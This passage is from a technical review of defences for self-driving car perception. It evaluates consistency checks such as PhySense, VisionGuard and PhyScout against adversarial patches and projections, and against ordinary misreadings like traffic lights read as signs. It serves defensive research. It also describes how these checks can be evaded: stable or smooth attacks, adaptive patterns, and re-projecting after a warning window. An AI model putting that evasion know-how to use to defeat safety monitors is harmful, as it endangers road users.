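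a = f² × (c₀ − 2c₁ + c₂)

where f is the number of frames a second. This calculation magnifies errors. At 20 frames a second, a 10 cm error in the current position changes the result by 40 m/s², far more than any car can achieve. PhySense ignores vertical movement, which is usually so small that noise would hide it.

PhySense scores size with Bayes' rule. It sorts each dimension into bins and uses a training dataset to calculate how likely each class y is for an object in bin b:

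P(y | b) = P(b | y) × P(y) / P(b)

Suppose 80% of the training objects are cars and 20% are pedestrians. If 10% of the cars and 40% of the pedestrians are about 1.7 m tall, an object of that height is equally likely to be either. If 50% of the cars but only 1% of the pedestrians have boxes about 1.8 m wide, an object of that width has a 99.5% probability of being a car.

For texture, PhySense takes eight small regions inside the object's box and compares the brightness of each pixel with that of its neighbours, a method called local binary patterns. A set of decision trees uses the combined results to estimate the probability of each class. Using several regions helps when a sticker covers only some of them.

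PhySense recognises behaviour with an attention BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes a sequence both forwards and backwards and gives more weight to the most informative moments. The network takes an object's position, velocity, acceleration and size over time, and outputs a probability for each behaviour, such as a vehicle turning left. Existing datasets label few behaviours, so three people annotated more, bringing the total to 13,857 examples. Simple rules then remove impossible behaviours from the network's output. If the network gives 60% to turning left and 40% to going straight, but the object has no sideways velocity, PhySense sets turning left to 0% and going straight to 100%.

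PhySense also uses rules to detect interactions between vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It extends the paths of two objects to the point where they would cross, and treats the objects as interacting if both would arrive there soon and at nearly the same time. Objects also count as interacting if they are close enough for their collision-risk areas to overlap, even if their paths don't cross. Further rules distinguish 25 kinds of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

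### Choosing labels for the whole scene

PhySense joins this evidence in a conditional random field, a graph with objects as nodes and interactions as edges. It looks for the combination of labels with the highest score:

E = Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + w₁(yₖ) × Σ_b pₖ(b) ] + Σ₍ₖ,ⱼ₎ I(k, j) × w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

Here yₖ is a possible label for object k. The sum over f adds its size and texture scores, and the sum over b adds the probabilities of behaviours that belong to that label. I(k, j) is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much behaviour counts for each class and how much an interaction counts for each pair of classes. A higher E means a better fit, although Yu and colleagues call it an energy. They train the weights by narrowing the gap between the scores of the labels PhySense would choose and the correct labels.

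Suppose a patterned sheet on the back of a slow car, A, makes the detector label the car as a pedestrian. A second car, B, is following A, and the ego vehicle sees both from the next lane. In this simplified example, each object has one size score, one texture score and one behaviour score, and w₁ equals 1.

For A, size gives 0.6 to "car" and 0.4 to "pedestrian". Texture gives 0.3 and 0.7, because the sheet hides the paint, and behaviour gives 0.5 to each. These scores add up to 1.4 for "car" and 1.6 for "pedestrian", so A's own evidence favours "pedestrian". B is clearly a car, with totals of 2.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". Let w₂ be 0.8 for two cars, 0.3 for a car and a pedestrian, and 0.2 for two pedestrians.

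| Labels | A's own score | B's own score | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car, B car | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| A pedestrian, B car | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| A car, B pedestrian | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| A pedestrian, B pedestrian | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The best combination labels both objects as cars, so PhySense's label for A differs from the detector's, and PhySense raises an alarm. Without B, PhySense would have given A the same false label as the detector.

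This works only if the weights separate the two cases. Drivers also interact with pedestrians, for instance by slowing down for them, and the published formula includes only whether two objects interact, not how. If w₂ were 0.7 for a car and a pedestrian, the false label would score 4.8 and the correct one 4.7.

PhySense keeps an object's label if the object matches one from earlier frames and its label has stayed the same in both PhySense and the detector. This focuses the calculation on new or disputed objects instead of repeating all of it in every frame.

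### Detection, correction and false alarms

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two collections of real drives, nuScenes and KITTI, and on 2,000 videos from the Carla simulator. They used five classes: bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car and truck. They used software to add patches from three published attacks to the objects and to rotate each patch with its object. The test covered only objects that YOLO labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

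| Data | Patch size | Attacks detected | Label corrected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Large | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | Large | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | Large | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.1% |
| nuScenes | Small | 100% | 98.15% | 4.8% |
| KITTI | Small | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | Small | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.2% |

The paper's false negative rate of 5.6% for small patches on nuScenes doesn't fit these figures. PhySense detected every attack in that test, but the paper counts an attacked object as a false negative if PhySense also gives it a wrong label. At that rate, PhySense could have corrected at most 94.4% of the labels, not the reported 98.15%. Averaging over classes instead of objects might explain the difference.

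In the same tests, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks and gave the correct label for 72.7%, with a false positive rate of 23.3%. Its developers had reported a false positive rate of 5% on a different dataset. Yu and colleagues found that the patches often failed in some frames, so objects seemed to jump between positions, and PercepGuard then mistook some cyclists for vehicles.

Each kind of evidence contributed to PhySense's result. When the team removed one and retrained the system, the correction rate fell from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions.

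Correcting labels is riskier than raising alarms. Suppose an attacker targets ten of the 10,000 objects a car passes. If the car always adopts PhySense's label, it fixes about ten wrong labels and, with a false positive rate of 5%, replaces about 500 correct labels with wrong ones. Many of these mistakes would do little harm, since PhySense mostly confused cars with trucks. A designer could also limit corrections to those that would change how the car drives. But the 98% correction rate on attacked objects is not enough evidence that automatic correction would make ordinary driving safer.

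Speed is less of a concern for PhySense. The first version needed about 70 milliseconds to run its steps one after another, and the texture step took more than half of that. Running steps in parallel cut the average to 37 milliseconds. A car at 30 mph travels half a metre in that time. In a simulator, adding PhySense changed the car's path by less than 3 cm on average along each axis.

The road tests involved 8.6 hours of driving in a Tesla Model 3, past cars with printed patches, screens and projected patterns. The researchers report results similar to those on the datasets, with a slight drop when other objects blocked the view. The Tesla only recorded the video, so the tests don't show how its own driver-assistance system would have responded. The screens and projections often failed in daylight, so the team tested them in garages and on dark roads.

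### Fooling PhySense and the detector together

An adaptive attacker has to make PhySense and the detector give the same wrong label. Yu and colleagues tried three ways to do this. When the patterns targeted texture and behaviour, the most heavily weighted evidence, 12.0% of them got past PhySense on at least one object. When the attack used only the two systems' final outputs as feedback, 7.0% did. The third attack, which targeted the way PhySense keeps labels from earlier frames, never succeeded. Most patterns failed because they couldn't keep the two labels the same over time.

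PhySense did better against adaptive attackers than SCEME or PercepGuard, but the attacks were also weaker. Parts of PhySense, such as its decision trees and rules, have no gradient that an attacker could use to work out how to change each pixel. The team therefore attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns and combines the best ones. A more determined attacker could train a differentiable model to imitate those parts and use its gradients. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough time and computing power could still succeed.

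PhySense also depends on neural networks that use the same camera images as the detector. Like PercepGuard, it can't detect hiding attacks. When a lidar detector supplied the 3D boxes, accuracy fell to 85.6%, because that detector missed some objects even without an attack.

One example of the threat in the paper is a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, but none of the five classes was a traffic sign. The two signs can have similar sizes and textures, and neither moves. The behavior of other cars might help tell them apart, since cars at a junction would stop for a stop sign but not for a speed limit sign, though this requires other cars on the road. Yu and colleagues mention vehicles slowing for stop signs as useful evidence, but their interaction rules cover only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

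### How VisionGuard turns motion into an alarm

In *VisionGuard*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) monitor the ego vehicle's motion, so their check doesn't need a detected object. They expect an attack that works only intermittently to make the car drive erratically. A car normally slows smoothly for a stop sign, but if stickers on the sign cause the detector to find it, lose it and find it again, the car may brake, speed up and brake again.

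GPS and inertial sensors measure the car's position, heading and speed, but the readings contain noise. A Kalman filter combines each reading z with a prediction s, which it calculates from the car's previous state and its acceleration. If the sensors measure the state directly, then

corrected state = s + K × (z − s)

where K reflects how far to trust the reading over the prediction. If the predicted speed is 10.0 m/s, the reading is 10.6 m/s and K is 0.25, the corrected speed is 10.15 m/s.

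VisionGuard then predicts the car's motion with ARIMA, a standard statistical model for data that change over time. In the form Han and colleagues use, a predicted state is a weighted sum of p past states and q past errors:

Sₜ = μ + φ₁Sₜ₋₁ + … + φₚSₜ₋ₚ + εₜ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + … + θ_qεₜ₋q

The constant μ and the weights φ and θ come from training, and ε is the error at each step. For the short-term prediction, VisionGuard takes five past states spaced five frames apart and predicts the next frame. For the long-term prediction, it takes the last five frames and predicts the next five.

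Suppose a car is braking for a sign and its speed in the last five frames was 10.0, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 and 9.2 m/s. The model predicts about 9.0 m/s for the next frame. If the detector loses the sign and the car starts to speed up, its actual speed might be 9.3 m/s, leaving a residual of about 0.3 m/s. VisionGuard calculates residuals this way from position, heading and speed together.

The system starts in a Normal state. If the short-term residual exceeds 0.2 and the long-term residual exceeds 0.4 in the same frame, it moves to Warning and adds up both residuals for up to 50 frames. It moves to Attack if the total passes 10 and otherwise returns to Normal.

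Residuals of 0.3 and 0.5 add 0.8 to the total in each frame, so a car that keeps moving this erratically triggers the alarm after 13 frames. If both residuals fall to 0.05 after the first three frames, the total is only 7.1 after 50 frames and the alarm does not trigger. The alarm is delayed because normal driving also causes sudden changes, such as braking for a red light.

### Perfect detection and a short test

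Han and colleagues say they tested nine attacks, but their main results table has seven rows, covering six published methods. The attacks hid signs, changed their labels, created false signs, or hid a bench from a system that combined camera and lidar. VisionGuard detected each attack in all ten of its simulated runs. It also detected three of the attacks in all nine scenes tested, including rain, fog and twilight. Ten detections in ten runs are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26% for any one attack, though the consistent results across scenes make a rate that high less likely.

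The calculation takes only a few milliseconds per frame, but the alarm takes longer because VisionGuard has to accumulate evidence. In the main tests, at 10 frames a second, Attack followed Warning after 5 to 30 frames, or half a second to three seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 40 m in three seconds and then needs another 15 m to stop. If Warning begins less than 55 m from the junction, the alarm may come too late.

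The team also drove a small unmanned vehicle towards printed stop signs on a closed campus road, starting from 10 m away at 5 m/s. VisionGuard detected the attacked sign in all 30 runs. In the example they describe, the alarm came at frame 40 of a 30-frame-a-second video. At a constant 5 m/s, the vehicle would have travelled 6.7 m by then and been about 3.3 m from the sign.

With ordinary signs, the false positive rate was zero when the sign was on the left and 3.3%, or one run in 30, when it was on the right. The average totals for attacked signs were 7.1 and 8.3, below the alarm threshold of 10 used in the simulations, so the team presumably used a lower threshold on this vehicle. This suggests VisionGuard needs adjusting for each new vehicle.

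Another test suggests that false alarms could be more common. The researchers varied the threshold over 20 benign and 20 attacked runs for each of six conditions, and the ROC-AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93. If a threshold catches every attack with a false positive rate of f, the ROC-AUC must be at least 1 − f. Catching every attack in these runs would therefore have meant flagging at least 7% to 14% of the benign ones, depending on the condition.

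Detection accuracy also depends on the length of the Warning period. At 45 km/h, a period of 100 steps detected every attack with no false alarms in 20 benign runs. A period of 80 steps missed one attack in 20, and 120 steps caused two false alarms. At 90 km/h, the best of the periods tested was 50 steps, so a car would have to adjust the period as its speed changed.

Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms by making the detector lose objects even without an attack. VisionGuard might also have trouble in busy traffic. Its ARIMA model learned from simulated drives in which the car accelerated gradually, held its speed, steered and slowed evenly to a stop. VisionGuard detected every attack in 15 scenes with one or two pedestrians, but city drivers also brake hard for reasons unrelated to false detections.

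In a comparison by Han and colleagues on 45 attacked runs, PercepGuard caught none of the attacks that hid a stop sign but all of those that made the detector read it as a 50 km/h limit. This is surprising, since stop signs and speed limit signs move through the image in the same way. Han and colleagues counted an attack as caught if a check raised an alarm in a single frame, and they give no false positive rate for PercepGuard. The second result may therefore mean only that PercepGuard raised at least one alarm in each of those runs.

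Other researchers will find the results of *VisionGuard* (2024) hard to repeat. Its code release contains saved data for one attack, and the team says there that it can't provide the data-collection process because the developers of the LGSVL simulator have stopped maintaining it. By contrast, Yu and colleagues have released PhySense's code, behaviour annotations and trained behaviour model.

### Whether an attack has to flicker

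VisionGuard relies on attacks failing in some frames. Han and colleagues reviewed videos of earlier attacks and report that none worked continuously. They also filmed a 60 cm stop sign from a vehicle approaching from 50 m away, and the sign was small in most of the 1,470 frames. Attack designers often train their patterns on all sizes equally, so a pattern may work well on a large nearby sign and poorly on a distant one.

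The researchers go further and present a theorem that fooling every frame becomes exponentially less likely as the number of frames grows. Let p be the chance that the detector still gets a frame right, N the number of frames, d the width of the image in pixels, and d₁ the width of the sign when the car first sees it. The theorem gives this limit for the chance of fooling every frame:

P ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ

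n = (2N/d) × (r + 1)

where r is ln(d₁/d) / ln((1 − p)/(2 − 3p)), rounded down.

They apply this to a 70-frame approach and conclude that an attack is extremely unlikely to fool every frame. If an attack works in 95% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. But the theorem's exponent is n rather than 70. For an image 416 pixels wide and a sign that is 20 pixels wide when first seen, r is 4 and n is only 1.7, so the limit is 0.95¹·⁷, or 92%. Lowering the limit to 3% would take about 2,900 frames, or almost two and a half minutes at 20 frames a second.

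The proof also multiplies the probabilities for separate frames as if they were independent, but a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the 70 frames form seven groups of ten, and the attack fools either all or none of the frames in each group, its chance of fooling all 70 is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If the attack works either for the whole approach or not at all, the chance is 95%.

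The videos are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they only show how earlier attacks performed. Attackers can train a pattern on the object sizes that matter, as Wang, Luo and colleagues did when they redesigned attacks around braking distance. An attack that makes a false sign appear may not need to fool the detector in every frame, because some cars store a sign after one detection.

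### When the car's motion stays smooth

VisionGuard works best when an attack succeeds in some frames and fails in others, and the car reacts to each change. But trackers exist partly to prevent such reactions, so the car's speed may not change even when the attack fails.

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the moment it comes into view. The car keeps driving towards the junction at a steady 30 mph, as it would on a clear road. Its GPS and inertial readings match the predictions, so both residuals stay low and VisionGuard never reaches Warning. The same happens if the detector reads the sign as a 30 mph limit throughout the approach. Han and colleagues acknowledge that VisionGuard "will not work" if an attack is stable enough to stay below the threshold, but say nobody has found a satisfactory way to build such an attack.

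A false sign can also produce smooth motion, because a car that stores a false stop sign and brakes evenly for it moves just as it would at a real one. VisionGuard has no map or other record of where the car should stop, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Slow changes are a related problem for any check that triggers only on a large residual. *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants* introduces a slow attack that the earlier anomaly detector SAVIOR misses, and adds lidar to help detect it.

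Han and colleagues assume that the adversarial object stays still, so they don't consider moving screens or projectors. They also exclude phantoms, such as the projected pedestrian that made a Tesla brake, and assume that nobody has falsified the GPS or inertial data. An attacker with a projector who knew the length of the Warning period could project the image again once it ended.

### Checking fixed points in the scene

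Two related checks compare the car's motion with the camera image. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from seven goals an attacker might have, from hiding an obstacle to falsifying the car's position. It then looks for five kinds of conflict that such attacks cause, such as an object that flickers or surroundings that don't shift as the car's supposed movement implies.

PhyScout locates distinctive image points, such as corners, in three dimensions using several frames. It then predicts where each point should appear next from the car's estimated movement and measures the average error. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car moves 1 m forward, the point should appear about 105 pixels from the centre. If falsified data indicate that the car moved 5 m, the predicted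 distance is about 133 pixels, and the 28-pixel error shows that the data conflict with the image.

This calculation needs no neural network of its own and runs on an ordinary processor. The team reports that PhyScout detects attacks within 100 milliseconds. They exclude very dim light, heavy fog and attacks that cover a whole sign.

Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extend the method to other robots. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement from points like these. For object attacks, their check uses the points inside a detected box. If the points are still where expected but the box has disappeared, the check reports a hiding attack. If the box remains but its label has changed, it reports a misclassification. A sticker doesn't interfere much with the check, because the sticker's corners move with the sign and can also serve as points.

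The check detected 99.5% of attacks outside fog, with average delays between 64 and 82 milliseconds depending on the attack. In fog, its success rate was zero, and on motorways it sometimes raised false alarms because it found fewer stable points at high speed. In the simulations, the researchers inserted false data directly into the driving software, for example by changing a car's label to "bird". They used printed patches only in a smaller test with a ground vehicle.

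Both object rules depend on a change in the detector's output, so, like AdvIT and ADAV, they miss a sticker that works from the first frame.

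## Telling ordinary misreadings, such as a traffic light read as a sign, from attacks

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not why, and some mistakes produce no mismatch. For example, a traffic light labelled as a traffic sign can pass the checks because most of the evidence they use fits either label.

### What error analyses have found

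There is little published evidence of detectors misreading traffic lights as signs. *YOLO-APD* (2025), which presents a pedestrian detector, includes a confusion matrix, a table of the labels a detector gave to objects of each true class. The detector labelled every red, orange and green light correctly, but it read 7% of signs showing 30 as 60 and missed another 14%. These percentages are consistent with one and two signs out of 14, so the test may have been too small to reveal a rare confusion between lights and signs.

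The reverse mistake, reading another object as a traffic light, is better documented. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for examining the errors of traffic light detectors. The detector studied mistook a pedestrian sign and the rear lights of cars for traffic lights, without any attack. Its confidence in these detections was uncertain, and the paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

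Some apparent errors come from mistakes in the annotations. Gou and colleagues found that some of the detector's confident "false" detections were real lights that nobody had labelled. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a light whose label changes between adjacent frames because annotators labelled each image separately. A check that learns from such labels may treat a real inconsistency as normal.

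Attack research has mostly left out traffic lights misread as signs. According to *SalienDet* (2023), the BDD100K training images contain 175,724 labelled traffic signs and 159,000 traffic lights. But Man and colleagues kept only road users when they tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, and Yu and colleagues did the same when they tested PhySense on other datasets.

### Why both labels look plausible

Traffic lights and stop signs both stand at junctions, near stop lines and crossings, so a check on the surrounding scene is little help in telling them apart. Both are also fixed to the ground, so their tracks look much alike and a motion check is little help either.

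A comparison with earlier frames doesn't help if the detector has mislabelled the light since the light first came into view. VisionGuard checks the car's own motion for erratic driving, so it misses the error if the car brakes smoothly for the supposed stop sign. A second model helps only if it reads the light correctly. Gou and colleagues found that their detector did poorly on lights that were dark or ambiguous, often because they were far away, in shade or partly hidden. Those conditions are hard for any model that uses the same camera.

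The bounding box contains two clues, one of which is the object's height above the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At a distance of 20 m, a light hanging 5.4 m above the road appears 200 pixels above the camera's level, while a stop sign centred at 2.4 m appears only 50 pixels above it. This clue works for lights over the road, but many lights are on posts beside it, much closer to the height of a sign.

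The other clue is the box's proportions. In four traffic light datasets, the average box is between 1.6 and 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, whereas a stop sign's box is roughly square. PercepGuard's network receives the height and width of every box, so it could probably learn this difference if trained on lights and signs as separate classes. The ratio would be less reliable at long range. The average light in one of the datasets is 11 pixels wide and 23 high, so a box drawn 4 pixels too wide would have a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.1. Some places also mount their lights horizontally, and a round sign with a plate beneath it can have a tall box.

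### Evidence that separates a light from a sign

A traffic light changes colour in a fixed order. If a supposed stop sign turns from red to green, the label is wrong, and the change is strong evidence that the object is a traffic light. But the car may pass a light before it changes. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 50 m in 3.7 seconds. If the light has a 90-second cycle that includes three seconds of yellow, the chance of seeing any change in that time is about 12%. Seeing no change is therefore only weak evidence that the object is a sign.

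The object's design can be checked sooner. A stop sign has eight sides and the word STOP, and a traffic light has neither, so rules like KEMLP's should reject the label "stop sign" for a light. Identifying the object as a light would require another rule, such as one that looks for a dark housing with a lit lamp. Checking for text is less useful for signs that have only a symbol, like the pedestrian sign in the *VATLD* example.

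A map can also show where to expect a traffic light. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built self-driving car that kept the last ten detections for each light it expected. For each sign, the car reported the most common label among the last ten detections. This rule removes a misreading that appears in four of the ten detections but reports one that appears in six. Smoothing removes brief mistakes whatever their cause, but it also hides label changes that could reveal an attack, so a consistency check should compare the labels from before smoothing.

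Zeus also had an ordinary fault that could look like an attack. The team had trained its light detector only on red and green lights, and its output for unlit lights was close to random. A label picked at random from red and green changes in half of all successive frames, as often as it would under an attack that works half the time. The team wrote a separate image-processing routine to recognise unlit lights and concluded that "off" should have been a class from the start.

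### Patches under traffic lights

Attacks on traffic lights have targeted the colour. Earlier researchers pointed lasers at the light or the car's camera. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues instead put printed patches under the lights, where people often hang posters. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector.

On images from four datasets, the patches made YOLO detectors read red lights as green. The dataset with the fewest classes was the easiest to attack. On two of the others, the patches also hid some lights and made the detectors report lights that weren't there.

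The team then printed patches for a portable traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. One version made the detector read red as green in digital images, but in print it only stopped the detector from finding the red light. A check designed for wrong labels would have missed the printed version because the detector gave the light no label.

The researchers also tested patches on a self-driving research car at a closed site. Its perception system, ATLAS, combines YOLO's detections with earlier frames and a map of the lights. ATLAS rejected lights that weren't on the map. When a patch hid a light that was on the map, ATLAS reported its state as unknown. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, one unaffected light was enough for the car to make the right decision.

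The attack was more successful at junctions with a single light, but the results depended on the weather. Under a clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the system's confidence. Under cloud, it sometimes made the system read red as green, and the car drove through the red light without slowing. Closer than 7 m, ATLAS sometimes switched rapidly between reading red and green, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 m, it always recognised the red light, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line, inside the junction.

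Pavlitska and colleagues don't give success rates for these drives, so the tests show that such an attack is possible on a complete system, but not how often it would succeed. They also say that the car was 1 to 7 m from the light, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the attack worked best from further away.

The map couldn't correct the colour because it stores where a light is, not which lamp is on. A rule that checks the lit lamp's position in the housing might do better. In a standard vertical light the red lamp is at the top, so a lit top lamp contradicts the label "green". The team didn't test such a rule.

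### What the error does to the car

If a car reads a red light as a stop sign, it will stop, but it may then set off as soon as the junction looks clear, while drivers on the other road have a green light. If it reads the red light as a speed limit sign, it may not stop. If it reads a green light as a stop sign, it will stop unnecessarily and may be hit from behind.

A system like ATLAS would probably limit the harm. If the map shows a light where the detector reports a sign, the system has no reading for that light and would probably treat its state as unknown, as ATLAS did when a patch hid the light. The car would then need a safe response to a light whose state is unknown.

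Ordinary failures at red lights already happen on public roads. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, partly because of reports that cars had run red lights while using the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving. Some drivers complained, without alleging an attack, that the car had not detected or displayed the light's state correctly.

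### Whether someone caused it

An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that cause ordinary errors. Gou and colleagues used software to make small, realistic changes, such as to brightness or colour, to images of 7,286 traffic lights that their detector had found. For 93.7% of the lights, they found a change that made the detector miss the light. The detector was least robust when lights were already dark or ambiguous, so a tree's shadow could have the same effect as a deliberate alteration.

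The detector's confidence is a poor guide to the cause of an error. The false detections of signs and rear lights had uncertain confidence, but attacks don't always produce confident mistakes either. The patches in the ATLAS tests sometimes only lowered confidence in the correct label. Whether an error disappears as the car gets closer doesn't help much, because distant lights are hard to read even without an attack, and the patches also stopped working at short range.

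Saved images are more useful. If several cars misread the same light, an engineer can compare their images with older ones from the same junction. A new poster under the light would suggest an attack, while an error that recurs at sunset every day would suggest glare. This comparison takes too long to help the first car, which has to respond before anyone knows the cause.

Detector developers can often fix the weakness without knowing whether anyone exploited it. When Gou and colleagues retrained their detector with extra examples of the lights it handled poorly, its average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.37 to 0.56 on altered lights and from 0.48 to 0.52 on ordinary ones.

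Tests of attack detection often leave out ordinary errors. PhySense was tested only on objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack, so its detection rates don't apply to objects that are hard to recognise even without an attack.

### Which checks can catch which swaps

A check can catch one class mislabelled as another only if the two classes differ in the property it tests. Suppose 95% of traffic lights and 90% of stop signs stand at junctions. A check that flags every "stop sign" away from a junction would catch 5% of the lights mislabelled as stop signs and wrongly flag 10% of the real stop signs. Now suppose 90% of lights but 5% of stop signs have a bounding box at least 1.5 times as tall as it is wide. A check that flags every "stop sign" with such a box would catch 90% of the mislabelled lights and wrongly flag 5% of the real signs. A more powerful network can't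 make the first check useful, because the two classes stand at junctions about equally often.

The table applies this to five errors, assuming the attacker doesn't know about the check. "Tested" means researchers have tried that kind of check on that kind of error, in some cases only in simulation or on other objects. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the check works.

| Evidence | Stop sign read as speed limit | Traffic light read as sign | Car read as person | False (phantom) sign | Hidden sign |
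|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding scene | Mostly misses (inferred) | Mostly misses (inferred) | Catches many (tested) | Mixed results (tested) | Catches many if the detector still proposes a region (tested) |
| Object's shape, size, texture or text | Catches most (tested) | Can catch (inferred) | Catches most, with other evidence (tested) | Catches signs without readable text (inferred) | Nothing to examine (inferred) |
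| Second model | Catches if only one model is fooled (inferred) | Catches if only one model is wrong (inferred) | Catches if only one model is fooled (inferred) | Catches projections, misses many posters (tested) | Caught one printed sign (tested) |
| Earlier frames | Catches a change of label (tested) | Catches a change of label (inferred) | Catches a change of label (inferred) | Misses a lasting sign (inferred) | Catches digital attacks (tested), misses lasting stickers (inferred) |
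| Object's track | Unclear (tested) | Misses, unless the box's shape helps (inferred) | Catches most (tested) | Catches signs on a moving vehicle (tested), misses roadside ones (inferred) | Misses (tested) |
| Car's own motion | Catches if the error flickers (tested) | Catches if the error flickers (inferred) | Catches if the error flickers (inferred) | Catches if the error flickers (tested) | Catches if the error flickers (tested) |
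| Map | Can catch if the map includes signs (inferred) | Can catch (inferred) | No help (inferred) | Rejected false lights (tested), should reject signs (inferred) | Noticed missing lights (tested), should notice signs (inferred) |

The entry is "unclear" because PercepGuard treats all traffic signs as one class, yet it caught every attack of this kind in the VisionGuard team's comparison. The team reported no false positive rate for that comparison.

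Every entry for the traffic light is an inference. The map and the object's own design look like the best evidence in this case. Researchers could test this without a new attack by relabeling some lights in recorded drives as "stop sign" and counting how many of the changes each check detects.

### Real signs in unlikely places

Checks can also reject a correct reading because the scene is unusual, as with a worker holding up a stop sign on a motorway.

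A consistency check that rejected unusual stop signs could cause a serious failure, such as driving past a stopped school bus. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall of its robotaxis' software after cars had driven past stopped school buses. In an earlier case in Atlanta, the company said, the car had approached from an angle at which it couldn't see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign. These incidents don't show that a consistency check was at fault.

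The stop arm on an American school bus is a stop sign that swings out from the side when the bus stops for children. It has no post and appears suddenly at close range, much like a false sign on a digital billboard. It can be as little as 45 cm across, half the width of a 36-inch roadside sign. If a system estimates distance from the usual size of a stop sign, an arm that size 20 m away will seem 40 m away.

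Motion is better evidence here. The driver extends the arm only when the bus has stopped, so a stop arm in use stays still, like an ordinary sign. A motion check might raise an alarm while the arm is swinging out, but it should accept the sign once the arm stops. The bus's flashing red lights are further evidence that the sign is in force.

A crossing guard's paddle is harder to verify. It is small, and it moves as the guard walks into the road or turns it round. Because a person is holding it, it doesn't fit a check that expects a sign to be on a post. A check could learn to treat high-visibility clothing as evidence that the person has authority, but an attacker could buy the same clothing.

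Detectors may be less likely to find such signs. When Man and colleagues displayed pictures on the back of a truck, YOLO recognised people in 63% of trials with a monitor and 59% with a projector, but stop signs in 40% and 20%. The stop-sign pictures showed only the top of the sign, and the researchers suggest that YOLO also relies on the post. The trials were small, but if this explanation is right, a detector could miss a genuine stop arm or paddle because it has no post.

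Traffic lights on the back of a lorry are real objects that the car should ignore. In 2021 a Tesla driver filmed his car's display showing one traffic light after another on an open road while the car followed a lorry carrying unlit lights. When both vehicles are moving, motion gives a consistency check good evidence, because the car gets closer to lights at a junction but may not get closer to lights on a lorry ahead. If both vehicles stop at a junction, motion no longer distinguishes the two cases, and the check has to use earlier observations of the lights or recognise the lorry.

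A stop sign pictured on a billboard stays still and can look just like a real one, so the car has to recognise the billboard around it or use a map that shows no junction there.

At roadworks, the map may be wrong. A temporary 30 sign looks like an error on a road with a mapped limit of 70, and a portable traffic light isn't on the map. ATLAS's rule for rejecting false lights could therefore reject a real light unless someone updates the map.

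Detectors can disagree about a temporary traffic light even when there is no attack. Pavlitska and colleagues tried six detectors on photographs of their portable light without a patch. All six found it reliably when it was green, with an average precision of at least 0.97. When it was red, the best detector scored 0.997 and the worst 0.23, although all six were trained on the same dataset. If a car compared those two, they would often disagree about an unaltered red light, and the car would have to stop for it even though one detector had found nothing.

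## Setting thresholds, testing the check and acting on an alarm

Attacks are rare, so a consistency check will raise most of its alarms when nobody is attacking the car. The rarer attacks are, the lower the false positive rate has to be and the more cautious the car should be about reacting.

### How many alarms are real

A check that raises an alarm on 5% of benign tracks, as PercepGuard did on recorded drives, would raise ten false alarms an hour in a car that tracked 200 objects an hour. If one track in 10,000 is under attack and the check catches 99% of attacks, it raises about one real alarm and 500 false ones per 10,000 tracks, so about 0.2% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

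The same answer comes from a formula for the odds that an object is under attack:

odds after an alarm = odds before × true positive rate / false positive rate

In this example, an alarm multiplies the odds by about 20, from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 500.

One track in 10,000 is also a high estimate, since it means the car encounters an attack every 50 hours. If the true figure is one in 10 million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

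An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if the response does little harm. If there is one real attack for every 500 false alarms, a response is worthwhile if it does at least 500 times as much good in a real attack as it does harm in a false alarm. Saving the images and running a second model probably meet that condition, but braking hard on a motorway almost certainly doesn't. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for responses that do little harm and a much higher one for braking.

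Chen and colleagues leave system builders to choose the threshold for the two-model check and refer them to existing techniques. A ROC curve helps but isn't enough to determine the threshold, because it doesn't include the attack rate or the consequences of a false alarm.

### Waiting for several frames or several checks

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after the check flags several frames in a row. If the check flags 5% of benign frames, and its errors are independent, it will flag all of any given five consecutive benign frames about three times in 10 million. If it flags 99% of frames under attack, it will still flag all of any given five consecutive attacked frames 95% of the time.

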